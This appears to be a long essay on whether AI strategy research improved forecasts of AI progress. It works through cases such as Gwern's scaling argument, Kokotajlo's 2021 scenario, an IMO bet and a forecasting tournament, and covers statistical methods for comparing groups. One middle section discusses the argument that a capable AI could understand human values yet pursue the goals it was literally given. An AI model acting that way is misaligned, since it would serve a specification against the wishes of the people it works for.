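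Legg argued from public evidence. He plotted fifty years of supercomputer speeds, extended the line to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. (The fastest machine of 2020 reached a little under half that speed.) The main question would then be whether anyone could find the right algorithms. For this he drew on neuroscience, which suggested that the brain learns from reward in much the same way as some existing programs. He thought each hint like this narrowed the range of designs researchers had to search. He also guessed that within ten years some kind of learned network could do what the brain's cortex does.

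The evidence Legg cited cannot be why he chose 2025, because he had been predicting that date for ten years. In the comments, Carl Shulman, whom Cotra later credited with several of her reasons, objected to the narrow range. He argued that other people with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before claiming 90% confidence. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. His forecast is good evidence that someone in 2009 could have sensible reasons to take such dates seriously, but weaker evidence that those reasons justified so much confidence.

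### Gwern and the GPT-3 paper

The pseudonymous writer Gwern is a more informative case, because he and his opponents were reading the same document, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It described a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. By Gwern's account, most researchers thought the results disappointing for the money. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that the results were evidence that simple neural networks become more generally intelligent when they are made larger and trained on more data.

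His argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text. Early in training it can reduce its errors by learning which letters are common, and later by learning words and grammar. The remaining errors occur where a good prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. These errors are rare, so fixing them barely changes the average error. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right might improve by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. On this view, a small further drop in prediction error can represent a large gain in ability.

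The other half of the argument is a measurement. OpenAI had published a formula for how prediction error falls with computing power:

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, the error would be 1.24, or 28% lower. Gwern saw no sign of the curve levelling off. He said he didn't know which new abilities the lower error would bring, and knew of no one who did.

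Gwern changed his mind partly in response to evidence. He had expected the curve to bend by about GPT-3's size, and the result surprised him. He had been highly sceptical of scaling when he first became interested in AI in 2004, and even the argument about prediction had never convinced him in the abstract. In his case, the essay therefore counts as a joint contribution of research and evidence. The disappointed readers had the same paper as he did, so the difference between their views and his must come from how they reasoned about it or from what they already believed.

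Gwern's lead time was about two and a half years if measured to the release of ChatGPT, but his lead over specialists may have been much shorter. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) recalls that within half a year researchers were explaining that they had predicted GPT-3's success all along. Some of that was surely hindsight bias, but if they had really accepted the point by then, he was only months ahead of them.

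He was worse at predicting how companies would behave. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. In 2022 he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction, since ChatGPT made those companies rush to release their own. Strategy research is supposed to help with such questions about institutions under competitive pressure, and being right about the technology was not enough to answer them.

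The notes are honest, but they make the pages harder to date. The 2020 essay now contains an editor's remark from October 2025 that answers one of the essay's questions. A claim about what Gwern concluded in 2020 should be based on a copy saved in 2020.

### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo (2021), *What 2026 looks like*, is an imagined history of the next five years, published in August 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for 2023 and each later year. In his story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and excitement about them peaks in 2023. By 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer before answering. AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026. ChatGPT appeared about fifteen months after publication,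 and the first models trained to reason at length appeared about three years after.

Kokotajlo explained how he made his predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He started from models that predicted text and asked what people would obviously try next. They would train the models to produce useful text, then let them write notes to themselves on the way to an answer, then have several models check one another's work. He reasoned to all of this from technology that already existed. He said he had been lucky with the exact years.

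Kokotajlo also used strategy research. He took his figures for falling costs from Cotra's forecasts and adjusted them because he expected progress to be about 50% faster. He assumed that better methods would cut the computation needed for a large model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or 1.58 times a year. Cotra had used about 1.3, and the rate was later measured at 3.0. In doublings per year, his estimate closed about 24% of the gap between hers and the measured rate. He was right to think that she was too cautious, but he still missed most of the algorithmic progress.

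*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the years 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct claims falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader spent about an hour scoring them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague on *AI 2027*. Still, the grader had no obvious reason to flatter the scenario, which was clearly wrong in predicting that new chip factories would end the chip shortage in 2024 and that interest in chatbots would fade.

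Kokotajlo's technical claims, like Gwern's, were more accurate than his social ones. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thought the effect was hard to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the scenario extravagantly, then lists its errors, including dating American limits on chip exports to 2024 when they came in late 2022.

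The scenario passes the first three tests comfortably. The fourth is harder, because Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop meant to produce such stories, and he hoped for a whole collection. If twenty people had written equally detailed scenarios, one of them would probably have looked impressive by 2026. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who criticised his errors to show a more accurate scenario of similar detail that they had written in 2021. The challenge is fair, and the right check is to grade every scenario from that year and see where his ranks.

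### One gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for a question on which their views of AI progress led them to different forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded that the forecasts covered any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had first said "at least 16%", but after emailing him Christiano treated 16% as the exact figure.

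The question's deadline was ambiguous. Christiano noted on the page of a prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the two had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the 2025 contest". If an AI had first reached the standard that October, people would have disagreed about the answer. Two systems reached it in July. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result, which the contest's organisers had certified. OpenAI had not entered the contest but tested its model on the same problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

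The likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who had thought he and Christiano were equally likely to have the better model of AI should now think it 67% likely that Yudkowsky does. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

Even the 67% is generous. Christiano wrote that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that neither man had thought about it carefully. In the replies, one person gave 30%, based on what they called just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. This forecast beat Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1.9 and Christiano's by 3.75. A market on the question also did better than either man, standing at 58% until a trader bet it down to 40%. But *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025)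 reports that by the summer of 2025, prediction markets rated a gold that year unlikely.

We can calculate how many such questions it would take to settle which of them forecasts better. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% is correct. Each question then has a 16% chance of giving him one bit of evidence and an 84% chance of giving Christiano 0.13 bits, so Yudkowsky gains 0.05 bits on average. Odds of 20 to 1 in his favor require 4.3 bits, which he could expect to reach after about 87 independent questions like this one.

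Christiano made a second forecast, which people rarely mention. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those contests at less than 4%, and he set a rule in advance for which problem counted as the hardest. It was problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which was algebra, but failed on problem 3, which was combinatorics. In 2025 both companies' systems failed on problem 6. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem, although Yudkowsky had given no number to compare with his.

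He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds. This helps separate reasoning from evidence, because an update announced in advance needs no new argument when the evidence arrives. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason to make the update smaller. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Anyone who had followed AI mathematics closely should have made most of the update before July.

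### Counting the misses

We can learn little from one forecast, and collecting many helps only if we include the failures. Suppose a writer made 60 claims about AI in 2020, and someone with no special insight would have had a 20% chance of being right about each. We would expect 12 to come true by luck. If 18 did, a list of only those 18 could look impressive because it would leave out the 42 that failed.

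Luck would give an average of 12 hits, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 3.1, so 18 hits is 1.9 standard deviations above average. Luck alone produces 18 or more hits about 4% of the time. This is mild evidence of skill if the claims are independent, but they seldom are, because a writer who expects fast progress will also expect bigger models, richer companies and a chip shortage. If the 60 claims come in 20 groups of three, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong, the standard deviation rises to 5.4 and 18 hits is only 1.1 standard deviations above average.

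The number of writers matters as well. If fifty people with no insight each made 60 independent claims, we would expect about two of them to get 18 or more right, and there is an 89% chance that at least one would. Readers in 2026 will remember that person and forget the rest. Kokotajlo named some of the other forecasters when he told Collier that Legg had been among the most accurate, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several other people at AI companies had expected AGI to exist by now. He added that far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years. A fair count has to include their errors too.

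The 20% in this example is the most important figure and the hardest to find. Kokotajlo got 19 of 35 claims right. If a well-informed reader in 2021 would have got 40% right, we would expect 14, and his 19 is 1.7 standard deviations above that. At 30%, his score is 3.1 standard deviations above what we would expect. The published grades include a rating of each claim's difficulty, from things everyone knew to things no trend suggested, but the grader assigned these ratings in 2025, when hindsight could make a claim look easier than it was. A better method would be to ask several people in advance to put a probability on each claim.

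### Ideas that never had a probability

Many of the most influential ideas in AI strategy are stated without numbers or dates, so people can later dispute what was meant. Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started such a dispute. It discussed Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long argued that it would be very hard to give a machine goals that reflect what people want.

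One of Barnett's examples was a talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. A score that captured what the broom's owner wanted would have to include the carpet, the safety of bystanders and much else. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could judge ordinary situations about as sensibly as most people. If programmers can ask a model how good an outcome is, they already have a rough version of that score. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected and that its researchers should say so. He did not claim that they had predicted machines too stupid to understand human values, or that an AI would pursue a good score just because one was available.

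Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the argument. They had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, and the difficulty was making it care about them. A model can predict what people would approve of without having that as its goal, as a salesman can understand a customer's interests without sharing them.

Bensinger published an essay in 2013 called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described an AI that understands what its programmers meant but pursues what they wrote instead. So it would be wrong to say these writers thought a superintelligence would misunderstand us. But these texts contain less about when a usable judge of human values would appear. Barnett's point was that people have such a judge now, while AI is still weak enough to experiment with.

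A way to make progress is to write out the different claims and ask how probable GPT-4's good judgement would have been if each were true. The figures here are only illustrations:

| Early claim | Probability of the observation if true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines won't understand human values until they are dangerously capable | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Nobody will have a usable score for human values before then | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 to 3 |
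| A machine that understands human values won't care about them by default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |

Language models count heavily against the first claim, but MIRI's writers can show that they did not hold it about superintelligence. Barnett attributes something like the second claim to them, but the evidence that they held it is mixed. They say they meant the third. Some people would put its ratio below 1, because chatbots behave decently as well as judge sensibly. MIRI's defenders reply that companies trained chatbots to give decent answers, so their behavior doesn't reveal what a much more capable system would do.

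The reply protects the third claim from refutation, but it also means that GPT-4 is not evidence for the claim. If its proponents expected a machine that understands but doesn't care, then both they and most of their critics would have predicted a machine that understands. Nobody can yet give the idea a lead time, because the decisive evidence has not appeared. Critics and defenders could still agree now on what a system would have to do to count for or against the idea, and so avoid having the same dispute in ten years.

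### Models with an old training cutoff

Early statements show only what a few unusual people thought and wrote down. A language model trained only on data up to April 2020, just before the GPT-3 paper, can provide a different kind of evidence about what could have been concluded then, because its training data contain nothing from later.

A researcher would obtain such a model and choose questions from a list written at the time. She would ask each question many times in different words and average the answers, then repeat the process with a new argument in the prompt. This could be Gwern's case for scaling, rewritten to use only results that were public by April 2020. Suppose the model's probability that most office workers will be talking to a machine by 2026 rises from 10% to 20%. The argument has then multiplied the odds by 2.25, an update of 1.2 bits, without any new evidence. Giving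 the model the GPT-3 paper instead of the argument would measure the effect of the evidence alone, and giving it both would complete the four-cell grid.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on text available by its date, so that economists could test predictions without the results being in the training data. A group at the University of Zurich trained a model called Ranke-4B on text written before 1914, so its training data contain nothing about the First World War. Such models are small by current standards, partly because old text is scarce. The obvious candidate for AI strategy in 2020 is GPT-3, whose training data end in 2019, but it reasons much less well than the people it would replace.

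It would be cheaper to tell a current model to pretend that it is 2020, but its knowledge of later events could still affect its answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore what they knew with models that really didn't know it. The instruction did not make them equivalent, even when the model reasoned step by step and its written reasoning never mentioned a later event. Fischhoff's students also had difficulty ignoring what they knew.

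Later text can also leak into a model with a genuine cutoff. For example, a program that collects web pages and files Gwern's essay under 2020 would also collect the editor's remark from 2025. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that models may contain information from after their stated cutoff and that search engines return later information even when users restrict the dates. *Bench to the Future* (2025) avoids the live web by giving the forecasting system a stored collection of pages for each question. Researchers can also test for leaks by asking about events that nobody could have foreseen. If a model with an April 2020 cutoff confidently names the winner of an obscure election that November, its output about chatbots can't be used to show what could have been concluded in April.

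The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a list from 2020 has 100 questions about whether something will happen by 2030, and 30 of the events have happened by 2026. The other 70 questions are unresolved because they have four years left. A researcher who tests a model on every resolved question will use only those 30, and a model that always answers yes will get a perfect score. She can avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed. It is harder to correct for hindsight in her choice of topics. She is interested in chatbots because she knows that they mattered, but in 2020 she might have asked about self-driving cars instead.

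Even without leaks, the model may not reason like the people it stands in for. It learned by predicting what people wrote, so its 10% may reflect what a typical author of 2020 believed rather than what the evidence supported. It can also give confident answers that its training data can't support. The grader of Kokotajlo's scenario tried using a model with a cutoff of October 2023 to mark the claims for 2022 and 2023. Its marks, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, and it marked a prediction for 2030 as though the outcome were known.

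A success is more informative than a failure. If a model with no leaks reaches the later view from old text, the old evidence was enough for at least one reasoner. If it doesn't, the evidence may have been too weak or the model may reason badly. A researcher can judge which is more likely by giving the model other questions that human forecasters answered at the time. Suppose the humans had an average Brier score of 0.18 on those questions and the model had a worse score of 0.24. Its failure to foresee chatbots would then be weak evidence about what the humans could have foreseen.

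## Choosing comparison groups

A language model with an old training cutoff stands in for people who never saw the later evidence. A *comparison group* consists of people who saw that evidence, such as the release of ChatGPT, but had less contact with strategy research. If people close to the research improved more than the comparison group, the research may have caused the extra improvement.

Suppose sixty strategists answer forty questions in 2021 and again in 2026, and their average Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.14. Sixty software engineers who have read no strategy research answer the same questions on the same dates, and improve from 0.25 to 0.18. The method called *difference-in-differences* subtracts one improvement from the other:

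(0.24 − 0.14) − (0.25 − 0.18) = 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03

The engineers' gain of 0.07 shows what five years of new AI systems did for people without the research. If the strategists would also have gained 0.07 without it, the research contributed only 0.03 of their 0.10 gain. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Researchers can't check it directly because they can't observe what the strategists would have thought without the research.

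The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of questions than on the number of people. Suppose the strategists' extra improvement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.12. With forty questions, the standard error is 0.12/√40 = 0.019, so an estimated extra improvement of 0.03 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero. Adding another thousand engineers would barely reduce the standard error, because they would be forecasting the same forty events.

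The method also does not count whatever the strategists learned before the first date. Suppose research had already brought their score down to 0.17 by 2021, and it then improved to 0.14. They improved by 0.03 and the engineers by 0.07, so the estimate is −0.04, even though the strategists were more accurate on both dates. A study should therefore report the starting gap next to the estimate and start from the earliest forecasts possible.

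### What each group holds fixed

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious comparison group, since they know the technical evidence at least as well as strategists do and most have probably read less about strategy. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed over the first three rounds. The fourth round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers thought it 50% likely that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people:

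| Survey | Year given |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The researchers' predicted date moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. A strategist whose date moved about as far over the same period can't treat the shift as a sign that strategy research helped, because people with less exposure to that research moved just as much.

In earlier years, however, the researchers' date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, while Cotra's moved by ten between 2020 and 2022. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had a median of 2034 in 2017, about 27 years earlier than the researchers' date. If AI does arrive that early, these strategists will have been more accurate than the researchers before 2022, and a difference-in-differences starting in 2022 would miss that early advantage. The comparison is rough because the three forecasts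 were for different events and Cotra is one person.

The surveys have other weaknesses as a comparison group. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, so the median can move because the field has new members. In the last round it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. The wording also affects the answers more than anything the researchers learned in eight years. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a larger gap, more than 69 years, for the 2023 survey.

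Staff at AI companies see models months before anyone else, so comparing them with outside strategists does not hold the evidence fixed. If the staff forecast better, private evidence could be the whole reason. A fairer comparison would be between two groups inside one company, only one of which reads strategy research. Nobody seems to have a suitable sample even for the simpler comparison between staff and outsiders. The AI Impacts team thinks its surveys under-represent staff of the leading companies because those companies now publish less. Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about a half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more.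 But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something they wanted to say.

Superforecasters have general forecasting skill but usually no special knowledge of AI or strategy research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. A strategist may beat a machine-learning researcher just because she has more practice with probabilities. If she also beats superforecasters, that explanation is less likely.

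Members of the public see little of AI beyond its products, but their answers are hard to interpret. In one survey, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. A reader raised this result in the replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and an institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. A gap between strategists and the public could therefore mostly reflect differences in familiarity with small percentages.

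### Was any judgement needed?

The simplest comparison is a trend line, which continues a past rate of growth and involves no judgement about the future. If a trend line scores 0.13 on the forty questions in 2026, the strategists, at 0.14, are ahead of the engineers but behind the trend line. Their research may still have helped them, perhaps by persuading them to trust the trend, but anyone could have got the same benefit by drawing the line.

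METR's time horizons allow a real comparison. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute also asked when it would reach eight hours. The groups' medians appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The trend lines below start from 1.5 hours on 20 April and use two doubling times, 210 days for METR's longer record and 135 days for 2025:

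| | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Trend, doubling every 210 days | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Trend, doubling every 135 days | 5.6 hours | March 2027 |

All three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were close to the slower trend line. But all three expected models to reach an eight-hour time horizon later than either line implied, so they seem to have expected the trend to slow. If the trend continues, that judgement will have made their forecasts worse. The early signs were against them, as METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The trend could still slow, and then the people who expected it would deserve credit for predicting something that extending either line would have missed.

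Forecasters can fail to beat a trend line. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest with questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In 2025 it scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat either a trend line or a forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line.

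The participants did have some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. A study that compared strategists only with the public could therefore find that strategists had a large advantage, even on questions where a trend line did better than both groups.

### Who had actually read the research?

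None of these groups was chosen to measure the effect of strategy research, so we have to guess how much of it each group had encountered. The best clue comes from the tournament. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the institute's report, as quoted by a reader of the institute's announcement. Arguments about AI risk circulate widely in that movement.

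Partial exposure makes the effect of research look smaller than it is. Suppose the experts improved by 0.03 more than the superforecasters, and meetup attendance was the only relevant difference between them. The share of people exposed differs by 33 percentage points, so the effect on each exposed person would be 0.03/0.33 = 0.09, three times the gap between the groups. But attendance is a poor measure of exposure, because people can go to a meetup to talk about malaria or read every paper on AI strategy without going to one. The 42% figure also includes experts on nuclear weapons and disease.

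The tournament's experts can count as partly exposed. Most of its superforecasters can't at the start, but the tournament then put them in touch with people who were exposed. METR and the institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Those specialists are a closer match to a group of strategists than either tournament group. Eight people are enough to find out what they disagree about, but too few to estimate a difference of 0.03.

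The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger but more mixed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Some of the think-tank staff must work on AI strategy, and some of the economists have probably never read any. Researchers could easily ask panelists which well-known strategy papers they have read, using a short list with a few invented titles to catch people who claim to have read everything. The answers would make the panel a usable sample.

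### Four months of argument

The tournament also came close to testing what effect arguments have without new evidence. It ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two group sizes may be swapped. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

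The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for questions beyond 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher, but only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues more than insight into AI.

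The two groups disagreed widely about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until the two groups converged. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially moved the other. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

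This counts against the idea that strategy research improves views mainly by persuading people who haven't yet heard it. The superforecasters had a financial reason to listen and heard the arguments from people who believed them, but they barely changed their views. If their views have changed since, new evidence is a more likely cause than the arguments they had already heard. That evidence may have led them to reconsider those arguments, as the flattering chatbots did for readers of the 2014 essay.

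Participants who replied to the announcement blamed the format. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another had learned a lot from conversations about such topics but doubted that a comment thread could teach as much. One said their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer people remained to make the experts' case. The failure to persuade may therefore be due as much to the comment threads as to the arguments.

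Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could check the answer for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The second finding supports the explanation better than the first, because someone can have a good reason to agree with others about 2024 and disagree about 2100. For example, she may think the danger begins only once AI can do research by itself.

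Little of the disagreement was about when AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had been developed by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Seeing better chatbots can convince people that AGI is near, but even a superforecaster who was certain of this would be much less worried than the experts. Comparing timelines is therefore a poor way to judge whether strategy research has improved views on risk.

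### One leaning in one world

On the questions about AI that have resolved, the tournament's experts did clearly better than its superforecasters, though both groups underestimated progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column is calculated as explained below.

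| | Experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, odds × 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 26% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 21% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 7% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 25% |

The likelihood ratios in the experts' favour for the four outcomes are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplied together, they give about 65 to 1, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better.

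But multiplying the ratios treats the four outcomes as independent, although all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If the outcomes amount to a single observation, the typical ratio, about 2.8 to 1, is fairer. The strength of the evidence lies between the two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

The last column multiplies the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on every question, which is roughly what someone would do who expected AI to move faster but knew nothing about the individual tests. The result is close to the experts' own forecasts, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the experts had a detailed understanding of what language models would learn or a general leaning towards fast progress. That leaning may have been well founded, and arguing for it was a large part of strategy research before 2022. But all four outcomes favoured people who expected fast progress,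 so they aren't enough to determine whether the leaning came from insight or luck.

The forecasts about climate technology are a reason for caution. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The climate experts and the AI experts may have been different people, but specialists in any technology may tend to expect a lot from it. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically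 significant difference.

To separate insight from a general expectation of fast progress, a study needs questions on which strategists expect less progress than other people do. For example, a strategist might expect AI to write most of a company's code well before it can run the company's purchasing. If she is right about both, a general expectation of fast progress can't explain her accuracy. A researcher can also multiply the comparison group's odds by a single factor, as in the table, and credit the strategists only with their accuracy beyond that of the adjusted forecasts. This treats the strategists' general expectation as luck, so it gives a lower bound on what they understood.

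Short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, which is another reason not to judge long-term views by near-term scores. Epoch AI similarly found that in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades, partly because he gives test scores less weight than Lifland does as a sign of progress towards it.

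### When the choice of group changes the sign

LEAP supplies what the tournament lacks, the same people answering the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 means the technology of the decade, 8 the technology of the century and 9 the technology of the millennium. The means for people who answered both times were:

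| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over the nine months, the experts moved up by 0.13 more than the public but by 0.19 less than the superforecasters. Whether the experts seem to have learned quickly or slowly therefore depends on the comparison group.

The superforecasters may have moved more because the progress of late 2025 surprised them more than it surprised the experts, who may have already allowed for it. That would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, which did fall from 0.36 to 0.17. Or the superforecasters may simply respond faster to news. We can't yet tell from the panel whether anyone's view improved, because 2040 is a long way off. Individual answers were also noisy. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their answer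 by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, so much of the movement cancelled out.

By 2026 the superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In the 2022 tournament the experts had expected faster progress. For example, they gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. This reversal may not mean that superforecasters learned faster from the evidence, because the two studies used different groups of experts. A panel with 60 economists is likely to expect AGI later than a group recruited heavily from effective altruism.

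The 2026 question also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, which makes it partly a forecast of opinion. Such questions are easy to misread. In a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one reader credits titotal with explaining an error involving similar wording in an earlier question, which led the institute to revise its report.

There may soon be a better comparison on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute has asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, much as it asked the tournament's participants in 2022. If enough of the same superforecasters answered both times, the change in their forecasts would show how nearly four years of new systems affected the views of people who had already heard the arguments.

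### Ideas that reach the comparison group

If strategists' ideas spread, the comparison group benefits from the research too, and the method subtracts that benefit from the strategists' gain. Suppose a third of the engineers had no contact with strategy research and improved by 0.05, while the rest had heard its main arguments from colleagues or podcasts and improved by 0.08. The average improvement is 0.07, as in the original example. The strategists gained 0.03 more than this average, but 0.05 more than the engineers who had no contact, so spillover may have hidden two-fifths of the research's effect.

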